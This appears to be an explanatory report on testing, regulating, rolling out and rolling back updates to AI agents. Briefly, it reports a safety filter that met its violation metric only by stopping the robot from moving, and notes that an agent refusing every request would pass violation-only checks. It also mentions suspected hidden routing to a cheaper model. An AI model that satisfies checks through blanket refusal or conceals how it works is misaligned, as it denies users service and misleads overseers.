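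### How many tasks a test needs

A test of the right ability can still miss a small regression if it has too few tasks. Suppose the old version of an agent solves 50% of tasks and the new one solves 47%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. This second figure is the test's power. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks each one needs is

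*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The result is about 4,400 tasks per version. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many.

A paired test, which runs both versions on the same tasks, needs fewer. Tasks that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so pairing removes much of the variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for comparing models. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, subtracts a term from the square bracket:

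2*r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If the correlation *r* between the two versions' results is 0.5, the developer needs about 2,200 tasks, and if it is 0.8, about 870. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of tasks required by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala warns that a common shortcut for adjusting the output of standard calculators gives only half the correct number.

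Even a paired test must be large because updates both fix and break tasks. If the old and new versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, a three-point fall means the update breaks about 14% of the tasks and fixes about 11%. A paired test on 500 tasks, the size of the benchmark that Bjarnason and colleagues used, would detect that fall only 27% of the time. Smaller tests are common in research. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that its 60-task test had a 7.9% chance of detecting a change that improved 5% of the tasks.

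Repeating each task also helps, because averaging over several attempts reduces the random variation in a model's answers. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this variation usually matters more than the choice of questions in paired tests. With the variances from one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point difference takes about 3,900 tasks if each version tries each task once, and about 1,300 if it tries each one ten times. But the total number of runs rises from about 7,800 to about 25,000. Adding tasks is therefore better than repeating them, unless the team is short of tasks.

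Repeating an evaluation can be expensive. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) estimated that evaluating every version of its agents once more would cost $16,130, and that doing so nine more times would cost about $145,000.

These calculations also assume that the tasks are independent. Ten repairs to the same program may all succeed or fail together, and then provide little more evidence than one. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty. A developer would need about nine times as many questions to make up for it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

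### How small changes hide one another

A release often contains several changes, and comparing it with the previous release shows only their combined effect. If a better model adds three points to a test score and a new prompt removes three, the score stays the same and the prompt seems harmless. Anthropic released the word limits alongside a new model, so comparing the old and new products could have hidden the damage the limits caused. Testing each change separately avoids this problem, but each test needs its own large sample.

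Testing each change separately can still miss harm that occurs only when changes are combined, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. To detect such harm, a developer must compare four versions of the agent: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both. If the combination does three points worse than the separate effects would predict, detecting the difference takes about four times as many runs as testing one change.

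Faults that affect only a few sessions are even harder to detect in an average. Suppose the bug in Claude Code had lowered the success rate from 50% to 47%, but only in the one session in ten that had been idle. The overall rate would fall by 0.3 points, and detecting that would take about 436,000 tasks per version. A test of only idle sessions would again need just 4,400. Developers therefore need far fewer tasks if they can identify the conditions that a change affects and test those.

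Running more tests makes false alarms more likely. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Anthropic's 3% drop appeared on only one of its evaluations, and the company has not published the number of tasks or the margin of error. However, the drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A developer can keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5% across 20 tests by setting a stricter threshold for each one, but each test would then need about 8,300 tasks per version instead of 4,400.

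Losses can also accumulate over several releases. A test with 4,400 tasks per version would fail to detect a one-point drop in the success rate about 85% of the time, and five updates that each caused such a drop would lower the rate by five points. Comparing each release with a much older version, as well as with the previous one, makes a gradual decline easier to detect.

### What outsiders can check

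Both companies had some warning before release. OpenAI's testers disliked the new GPT-4o, and Anthropic's tests showed that lower reasoning effort reduced quality. But OpenAI gave more weight to user approval and Anthropic to speed, both of which they could measure. Anthropic had no such warning of the other two faults in Claude Code, where better tests might have helped.

Readers cannot judge from two failures how well release tests work overall, because neither company has published a list of the bad updates its tests stopped. Both accounts also come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in presenting their faults as honest mistakes that they have since corrected. The interviews by Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide a partial check on OpenAI's account.

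InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit of Claude Code by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had become more likely to edit code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings fit Anthropic's explanation, but the session files alone cannot show which change was responsible.

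Users also raised points that Anthropic's account does not cover. Some found that Claude Code was passing tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, which they could see only in the detailed logs. Another reported that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic announced that it had removed the word limits. Anthropic says it deleted old reasoning for speed, but one commenter suspected that this was an excuse and that the real aim was to save money. Outsiders would need Anthropic's internal records to know whether cost played a part.

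## When an update needs fresh approval

Release tests help a developer decide whether to ship an update. For some products, the law also requires an assessment before the first sale, but it covers only one version, and the product keeps changing. Requiring a new assessment for every change would delay repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, aims to review the most common type of medical-device application within 90 days. Even the slowest of the five coding agents described earlier, at 1.5 releases a week, would have about 19 releases in that time. But if changes never needed a new assessment, a developer could get a cautious version approved and then replace it with a riskier one.

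### The AI Act's test

Under the AI Act, routine updates to a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, don't need a new assessment, but a "substantial modification" does. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Providers of recruitment systems carry out this assessment themselves, so "approval" under the Act is often the provider's own judgement, which the authorities can challenge later.

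A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. The intended purpose is the use, including the conditions of use, that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can plan for a second purpose from the start, but must then assess the system for that purpose too.

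*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives examples of changes that could affect compliance. A provider might retrain a system on data that changes its accuracy for some groups of people, or add functions that let it use outside tools and act more independently. It is less clear whether an improvement counts, since a new model that makes fewer mistakes also affects accuracy. The test in the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the risk. This suggests that a pure improvement would not count, but the Act's definition has no such limit.

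Under the Act, a substantially modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. The new assessment can be less work than the first, because the Blue Guide lets a manufacturer reuse tests and documents for anything the change does not affect.

The Act also says that when a system keeps learning in use, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them during the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE notes that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers therefore have to choose how much to plan for. A broad plan takes more work at the start, because the provider must show that everything in it complies, but it avoids new assessments later.

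### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system and must carry out the new assessment. The same happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and writes a prompt template that makes it rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't changed the model.

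Suppose instead that a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and some people in the personnel department start using it to compare candidates. Nobody decided to create a recruitment tool, and it is unclear whether the company has become a provider. An agent could cause the same problem if it screened applicants as one step in a larger task. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. After the draft appeared, CERRE still wanted the Commission to clarify who is responsible when neither the developer nor the deployer chose that purpose.

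A general agent may also be high-risk from the start. Under the draft guidelines, a provider is deemed to intend high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly useful and does not exclude them, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

The original provider must give the new provider the information and technical access needed for its assessment, unless the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. But the Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original one about the modification. A developer could therefore keep updating a model without knowing that someone's hiring tool depends on it.

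### New dates and missing guidance

The high-risk rules had been due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus took effect six days before that, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), and postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

One reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards, which are technical specifications a provider can follow to have its system legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to an updated edition of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

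A high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's introductory text treats such a change as equivalent to a substantial modification. The exemption for existing systems gives providers a reason to sell a system before the deadline and then avoid improving it. The cut-off date has caused confusion. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in July 2026 that it follows the postponed dates, whereas another firm, Slaughter and May, wrote before the Omnibus was law that it remained August 2, 2026.

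The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. The Commission had planned to develop them during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It had not issued them when CERRE wrote in June, and a Portuguese government list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, gives no date for them. Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk appeared on May 19, 2026, more than three months after the February 2 deadline.

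CERRE recommends that the guidelines on substantial modification combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not qualify. EU guidance on medical devices already does this for software, with a flowchart. The lists should cover changes to prompts, tools, safeguards and human oversight as well as to the model. Routine updates should normally need no new assessment, since providers might otherwise put off improvements. CERRE also wants the Commission to explain when expanding a system's use within one listed area, such as recruitment, counts as a new purpose, and what information the original provider must share. It wants lawmakers to align definitions over time where the AI Act and other safety laws use the same term differently.

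Companies that frequently update AI products would benefit from such a narrow reading. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among those that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents. The concern about delayed improvements is reasonable, but it is based on incentives, and CERRE has no data on how many updates the rules would deter.

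Another of its recommendations concerns A/B tests before a full release. The Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a provider tries a new version of a hiring agent on some real applicants, the authorities could regard this as deploying a modified system, which would require the new assessment before the test. The Act separately allows providers to test high-risk systems on real people if they have a registered plan, official oversight and the participants' informed consent. These conditions are much more demanding than those of an ordinary A/B test, in which users may not know they are taking part.

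### Modified general-purpose models

The Act has different rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that agents run on. A company that trains someone else's model further can become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which is met if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses one-third of the Act's threshold for the relevant class of model instead. The Act's threshold for models presumed to pose systemic risk is 10²⁵ calculations.

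Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a customer adapts it to recruitment with another 10²³. The customer would have to use 100 times as many calculations to reach the threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission accepted that few modifications would currently qualify. A customer that qualifies has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the new training data.

The threshold is easy to apply, but further training or new tools can change an agent greatly without using much computing power. If the changed agent has a high-risk use, the test for substantial modification may still apply to the whole system.

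When a developer trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. The developer therefore does not become a new provider, but it may have to update its safety report. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that further training, access to new tools, a new kind of use, a serious incident or another change has materially undermined this explanation. If they make such a change deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

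The Code thus covers changes to tools that the one-third threshold misses, but the developer decides whether a change is material. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and urging the EU to build the capacity to check them. Information from actual use can help with such checks. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the AI Office told the Code's signatories at a July 2026 meeting that analysing how people use a model can form part of their monitoring after release.

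### Approving future changes to medical devices

American medical-device law lets a manufacturer ask for approval of future changes along with the product. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining heart-monitoring software to give fewer false alarms.
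- **Modification protocol.** It sets out the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, the tests that the new version must pass and how it will deliver the update to users.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of testable changes, so a plan to "improve the model" would be too vague.

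The FDA accepted such a plan for later modifications before the 2022 law, when it authorised Caption Guidance in February 2020. The software helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The authorisation shows that a regulator can agree in advance to changes in AI software, but not whether the changes helped patients. The FDA publishes its summary of a device at authorisation, so the summary cannot show how many updates followed or how well they worked. A useful study would compare how quickly manufacturers with and without plans repair faults, and how often their updates cause new ones.

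### Approving the process for car updates

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, governs software updates in vehicles. An authority first approves the manufacturer's system for managing updates, and the certificate lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer decides whether it affects any feature covered by the vehicle's official approval, such as the brakes or steering. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. The manufacturer can release other updates without asking, but must record how it reached its decision.

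The regulation also requires the vehicle to reject updates that do not come from a genuine source, and to return to the previous version or a safe state if an over-the-air update fails. Manufacturers can give the software behind each approved function an identification number, which inspectors can read from the car and compare with the approval. The number changes when the manufacturer makes a software change that requires a new or extended approval.

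The EU has applied the regulation to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles, with few exceptions, since July 2024, so it now covers mass-market manufacturers. The United States does not apply it, which is why Tesla's Autopilot recall followed different rules. A certificate shows that a manufacturer has suitable procedures, but not that its updates cause fewer crashes. Any effect on crashes would be difficult to measure because the EU introduced rules on cybersecurity and driver assistance for new cars on the same dates.

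The FDA reads the plan for changes to each device, while authorities under Regulation 156 mainly check the manufacturer's procedures and then examine the most important updates. The AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance, but no regulator has to read the plan for a recruitment system before the system goes on sale. A provider with a vague plan might learn that the plan was inadequate only after an investigation.

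### A hiring agent and three changes

Suppose a software company sells a hiring agent to a retailer in 2028. The agent ranks applicants for shop jobs, and a recruiter reads every application before rejecting anyone. The company has assessed the agent for this use. It then fixes a typo in the system prompt and replaces the model. Later, the retailer wants the agent to reject weak candidates without review.

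| Change | Effect on compliance | Effect on purpose | Likely result | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected typo | Usually none | None | No new assessment | How much testing is needed to show that nothing changed |
| New model | Probable, if accuracy or the treatment of some groups shifts | None | New assessment, unless the first one planned for the change | How large a shift counts, and whether an improvement does |
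| Rejection without review | Yes, because it removes human oversight | Possible, if the instructions describe the agent as an aid to recruiters | New assessment, unless the first one covered it | Whether this is a new purpose, and who becomes the provider |

Calling an update a typo fix is not enough to decide whether it needs fresh approval. Correcting "candidtaes" to "candidates" in a hiring agent's prompt should make little difference, though it could still alter some rankings because a model's answers depend on its exact instructions. If the prompt demanded "15 years of experience" when the company meant "5 years", correcting the typo could change most of the shortlist. The agent would then behave as intended, but the company may have assessed the version with the mistake, in which case its approval may not cover the corrected one.

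CERRE uses a similar example, in which a vendor replaces the model in a hiring tool and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated. The company could argue more strongly that the change was anticipated if its plan named the tests and limits for a replacement than if it only mentioned future models. If the developer of the underlying model replaces it without notice, the company might not know that it needs to run those tests. Pinning the tool to one version of the model would help only until the developer retires that version.

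Letting the agent reject people is the clearest case for a new assessment. The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and the company assessed this agent on the basis that a recruiter would check its work. European data-protection law also restricts fully automated decisions of this importance, and a new assessment would not remove that restriction.

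It is harder to say who must carry out the assessment. If the retailer connects the agent to its applicant database and writes instructions for rejecting people, the retailer has probably become the provider. If it only changes a setting the company supplied, it can argue that the company planned for this use. CERRE raises the same doubt about a personnel department that lowers the cut-off for a shortlist using the vendor's controls. The tool may then treat applicants differently, even though no code or training data has changed.

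### How small changes add up

An agent can also gain the power to reject people through several smaller changes. Suppose the company first gives it read access to the applicant database to answer recruiters' questions. A month later, the company lets it draft emails, and then send emails arranging interviews without confirmation. Finally, the company lets it mark applications as closed when a candidate withdraws. Each change seems minor, but together they give the agent everything it needs to reject a candidate. Only an instruction in its prompt now prevents this, and nobody has assessed whether that instruction is reliable.

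Small losses in performance can also accumulate, and they may fall on one group. Suppose the agent originally shortlists 40% of both older and younger applicants, and the company treats any shift of less than two percentage points as routine. Ten updates each lower the rate for older applicants by one point. Each update counts as routine, but the agent now shortlists 30% of older applicants, making them a quarter less likely than younger ones to reach the next stage.

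Comparing the second update with the version originally assessed would have exposed the problem. The Act's definition supports this comparison because it refers to what the provider planned in the initial assessment, not to the previous release. But a provider that checks only whether each update is substantial could easily miss their combined effect. CERRE therefore suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessments to check whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification. These reassessments would need large samples and, as CERRE acknowledges, would add to providers' work.

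An update to one system can also affect others that depend on it. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on more recent patients, under a plan that its assessment covered. Its estimates become more accurate for elderly people, but the alarm system still uses them as it used the old ones, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Neither provider has made a substantial modification, yet the combination has become less safe. A plan for a component would need to include tests with the systems that depend on it, but its provider may not know which systems those are.

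### A plan for an agent that learns

The FDA's three-part format could be adapted to a hiring agent that learns from recruiters' corrections by writing notes in its persistent memory. The FDA would expect the provider of a retrained model to list the changes in advance. The hiring agent's provider cannot list the notes in advance, but it can restrict their subject and effects. The description could allow notes about job titles, qualifications and scheduling but forbid notes about age or health, as well as any change to the agent's tools, permissions or scoring rules.

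Under the protocol, new notes might go into a separate copy of the agent's memory and take effect only after weekly tests. The provider would run the agent with the new notes on a fixed set of old applications and compare the results with those from the version it first assessed. If the shortlisting rate for any group fell by two points or more, the notes would stay out of use until someone reviewed them. The impact assessment would explain how a harmless-looking note could cause discrimination. For example, a preference for "recent graduates" would exclude many older people without mentioning age.

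Such a test would need about 4,700 applications from a group to detect a fall from 40% to 38% in that group, using the formula for paired tests given earlier and assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results. A large software company could collect these from many customers, subject to privacy law, but a small one probably could not. The small company might have to accept a wider limit or let the agent learn less.

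It is unsettled whether this plan would qualify for the AI Act's exemption, which covers changes that the provider has "pre-determined". A regulator could decide that limits on an agent's notes and results do not determine the changes themselves. The provider could reply that nobody can predict exactly what a learning system will learn, so the exemption would cover almost nothing under a stricter reading.

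The Act requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased results influence what the system learns next. If recruiters tend to pass over older applicants, the agent may learn to do the same. If the provider then tested the agent by how often it agreed with those recruiters' past decisions, the bias would count as an improvement. To avoid this, the provider would need people who had no part in the original decisions to reassess the old applications.

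## Gradual release and rollback

Release tests and legal assessments take place before users receive an update, so both can miss faults that appear only in real use. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study titled "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". Developers therefore release an update in stages and keep the old version ready in case they need to restore it.

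### The stages of a release

During a shadow run, the old version handles live requests while the team records what the new version would have done. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses such as clinical software, because the team can check accuracy without putting patients at risk.

Shadow runs are less informative for agents than for programs that answer one question at a time. If the new version would have asked the customer something that the old version did not, it gets no reply, so the team cannot see what it would have done next. A second model can imitate the customer's reply, as in OpenAI's tests of coding agents, but how realistic the run is then depends on how realistic the imitation is.

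The new version first acts on real tasks in the canary release. For a prompt change, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending it 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. During a soak period, the team holds that share constant for longer before expanding. This helps with faults that take time to develop, such as bad notes building up in an agent's persistent memory. Anthropic promised soak periods after the faults in Claude Code.

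The table applies these stages to an imaginary agent that handles refunds in a million sessions a day. The thresholds are only examples.

| Stage | Sessions a day that the new version controls | What the team watches | Stop condition | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | None | Refund decisions that differ from the old version's, and attempts to use forbidden tools | Reviewers find more wrong decisions than the old version made | The engineer in charge of the release |
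| Canary release | 10,000 | Completed tasks, complaints, leaked data and unusual tool calls | Any leak, or a clear fall in completed tasks | An automatic switch for leaks, the engineer on duty for the rest |
| Waiting period | 10,000 | Returning customers, growth of the agent's memory, and costs | Results get worse the longer customers use the agent | The engineer on duty or the head of customer service |
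| Full release | 1 million | The same measures, and reports of rare, severe harm | One confirmed case of severe harm | Anyone on duty |

*Statement 36*, part of an Australian government standard for agencies that use AI, recommends a similar division of authority. Software restores the last stable version after a critical failure the agency defined in advance, and a person decides what to do about other failures. Automatic switches are fast, but chance variation in an agent's results can trigger them. If software compared the two versions every hour, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would stop 71% of harmless releases on the first day (1 − 0.95²⁴, treating the checks as independent). An automatic switch therefore works best for events that are always failures, such as a leaked password.

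The engineer on duty should be able to stop a release without permission from the manager who wants it. Stopping by mistake usually just delays the update by a few hours, though the delay can do more harm if the update is an urgent repair. Continuing by mistake can harm many users. Ge and colleagues describe a proposal to add an independent review between the canary and the wider release.

### How many sessions a canary needs

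The chance of seeing a fault at least once in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the share of sessions in which the fault occurs. A canary of 10,000 sessions a day should produce about ten cases a day of a 1-in-1,000 fault. A 1-in-100,000 fault occurs about once every ten days, and the canary would take 30 days to reach the 300,000 sessions that, as calculated earlier, give a 95% chance of one case. A 48-hour canary would have only an 18% chance of one.

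Thirty days without a case would suggest that the fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions. But at a million sessions a day, a fault just below that rate could still harm nearly ten people daily after full release.

These figures assume that someone recognises the fault when it happens. Suppose 1% of sessions already fail for ordinary reasons, and a 1-in-1,000 fault looks like those failures. The canary's daily failures would rise from about 100 to 110, which is within normal variation. The team would need about 163,000 sessions on each version, or 16 days, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using the formula given earlier for two separate samples.

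A canary reduces the number of people harmed while the team responds to a fault, though it does not prevent the first case. After a full release, a 1-in-100,000 fault would first appear within a few hours on average. If the team then took a day to understand and stop it, about ten more people would be harmed. In the canary, the same delay would add a 10% chance of one more case.

Gradual release and rollback protect well against errors like a wrong refund, but not against harm so severe that one case is too many. If an agent can delete a hospital's records, the team must limit what any version can delete and, before release, test the rare conditions it can think of.

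Urgent security fixes cannot wait for a 30-day canary, because most users would remain exposed to attack in the meantime, but a shorter canary still helps. If the refund agent's developer released a fix to 10% of sessions for one hour, the canary would cover about 4,200 sessions and have a 98% chance of showing a fault that occurs in 1 in 1,000 sessions. The developer would have to accept the risk of missing rarer faults.

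Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on December 5, 2025, during an urgent fix. It was gradually releasing protection against a critical flaw in React, a common tool for building websites, when it noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. It turned the tool off through a system that sends settings to its whole network within seconds. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported that the resulting outage lasted 25 minutes and affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

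Cloudflare released the urgent fix in stages but sent out the seemingly harmless settings change all at once. It later wrote that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary" and began releasing settings in controlled steps, as it already did with code. By spring 2026, it had finished that work and revised its emergency procedures. A developer could make the same mistake with an agent by releasing new models gradually but adding a line to the system prompt for everyone at once.

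### Two experiments with robot software

Two April 2026 studies by overlapping groups of researchers measured how well staged release and rollback work. Both used simulated robots, so the researchers could plant faults and count how many were caught.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm new versions of its skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects. For each skill they made six sound versions and eight faulty ones, some of which asked for wider permissions or weakened the robot's ability to recover from failure. Each version went through registration, compatibility checks, a sandbox (an isolated test environment), a shadow run, controlled activation and monitoring, and was rolled back if it went wrong. One arm cannot run two programs at once, so the shadow version ran in a parallel simulator. The researchers compared this process with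 never updating and with installing every new version immediately.

The experiment ran six rounds of updates 15 times. By the last round, the rate of unsafe activations was 60% with immediate installation and zero with staged release. But the robot with staged release completed 67.4% of its tasks, compared with 65.5% for the robot that never updated and 72.9% for the one that installed every update immediately. The paper describes this as keeping most of the benefit of upgrading, but on these averages staged release kept about a quarter of the gain in task completion. The difference in completion between staged and immediate release could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.094).

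The shadow runs caught 40% of the regressions detected before activation, and the sandbox had missed all of that 40%. For example, some versions retried an action too often, but only under live timing. The figure does not show how many faults both stages missed.

The researchers then disturbed updated robots with sensor noise, delays and changes in the position of objects. Rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of cases (79.8% in the abstract, 79.6% in the results). About one in five rollbacks failed even though the simulator could restore an earlier state instantly. A real arm might be holding something heavy, which could make rollback harder. The planted faults also matched the properties that the checks measured, so real faults could be harder to catch.

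An update can break the procedure for rolling it back. The paper gives the example of an updated grasping skill that uses 40% more force and skips an alignment check. The new version succeeds more often, so it would pass a canary test that measured only success, but the rollback procedure relies on the alignment check.

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared testing a new version before promotion (putting it into use) with rolling back after performance dropped. They ran each method four times, with a two-armed robot learning to put a peg in a hole over 13 rounds of training. In three rounds of each run, they replaced the new version with one damaged by random noise.

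The test compared the new and current versions over 30 attempts each and refused the new one if its average reward was more than 10% lower. It refused all 12 damaged versions, which was almost guaranteed because the researchers had chosen an amount of noise that would lower reward by more than 10%. It also refused an average of 22.5% of the undamaged versions, with none refused in two runs and 40% and 50% refused in the other two. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a version worse.

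In the rollback runs, the robot installed every version and rolled back if its reward fell more than 15% below the median of the previous three rounds. This caught nine of the 12 damaged versions, and the robot never rolled back without cause. All three misses came from one run, where the drops were between 6.0% and 13.4%. A developer that sets a 15% limit accepts any smaller loss, including one that lasts for months.

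Testing an update before release protects users but delays some good updates. Rollback avoids that delay, but users experience the fault before the developer reverses the update. A developer can use both, so that rollback can reverse faulty updates the test misses. The exact rates are weak evidence about office agents because they come from only four runs per method on a simulated task.

The same paper reports that the researchers had mistakenly judged a safety filter only by how many rule violations it prevented. On five of six tasks it prevented at least 98% of them, but mainly by stopping the robot from moving. The robot completed no tasks with the filter on, although it had completed very few without it. If a canary release's stop conditions were based only on violations, an agent that refused every request would also pass.

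### Why the old version may not restore the old behaviour

Restoring the previous model may not be enough if the update also changed the data the model uses. Many agents search documents through an index that represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers. If an update rebuilt the index with a different method, the old version may search it with incompatible numbers and find the wrong documents. *Reshaping the SDLC* therefore recommends rolling back the whole configuration rather than the model alone. Even that may not help if something outside the system has changed, such as the layout of a website the agent uses.

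A saved state can also be a bad place to restart. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically sound snapshot may contain a document that failed a check, or a plan based on outdated assumptions. The team must choose a suitable snapshot, which may not be the latest. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent resumes with a combination of memories, assumptions and outside effects that never existed together. It found this problem in all five agent frameworks it tested.

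Rollback cannot recall a payment or a message, and it may cause the agent to send it again. Suppose an agent sends $500 and then crashes, and its software restores it to a point just before the payment. The agent has no record of paying, so it pays again. Banks can recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but a language model may generate a new number on the second attempt, which makes the second request look like a new payment.

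Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank in *ACRFence*. All ten restored runs paid twice, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. They also found reports of repeated actions or related problems, including duplicate emails, in 12 agent frameworks. A restored agent may also reuse a permission. If a manager approved one deletion, the agent may treat that approval as unused unless the service that checks it keeps its own record of its use.

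Researchers have paid little attention to reversing such effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. Mechanisms for undoing actions outside the agent, such as payments and deletions, were even rarer.

### Restoring instructions but keeping memories

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring an agent's instructions also restores its behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and its prompt included a self-description that told it how to behave. The original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for short, decisive answers with few caveats.

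Tallam compared four conditions. In the control, the agent had the original description and no memories. The edit-only condition changed only the description. In the third condition, the agent had the edited description and built up memories from repeated conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence. In the reverted condition, Tallam restored the original description but kept those memories.

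The agent then answered five questions about risky business decisions, such as whether to release a software fix or how to handle a suspicious payment. A larger model from the same family, GPT-4.1, scored the answers. "Edited style" measures how concise and decisive the answers were, and "match" measures how well they fitted the description in use at the time.

| Score | Control | Edit only | Edit and memories | Reverted |
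|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited style | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Match | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Bias to action | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Awareness of uncertainty | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The edit and memories together raised the score for the edited style from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the description, the score fell only to 5.4, so the share of the change that remained was

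(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change therefore survived, and the agent's answers no longer matched the description it was supposed to follow. Someone who checked only the restored text would have thought the rollback was complete.

The 0.68 is weak evidence for agents in general, because it comes from five tasks, one family of models and a judge model from the same family. The memories also recorded that users liked quick, confident answers, so the agent may simply have been following those preferences. Tallam did not test whether deleting the memories would restore the old behaviour.

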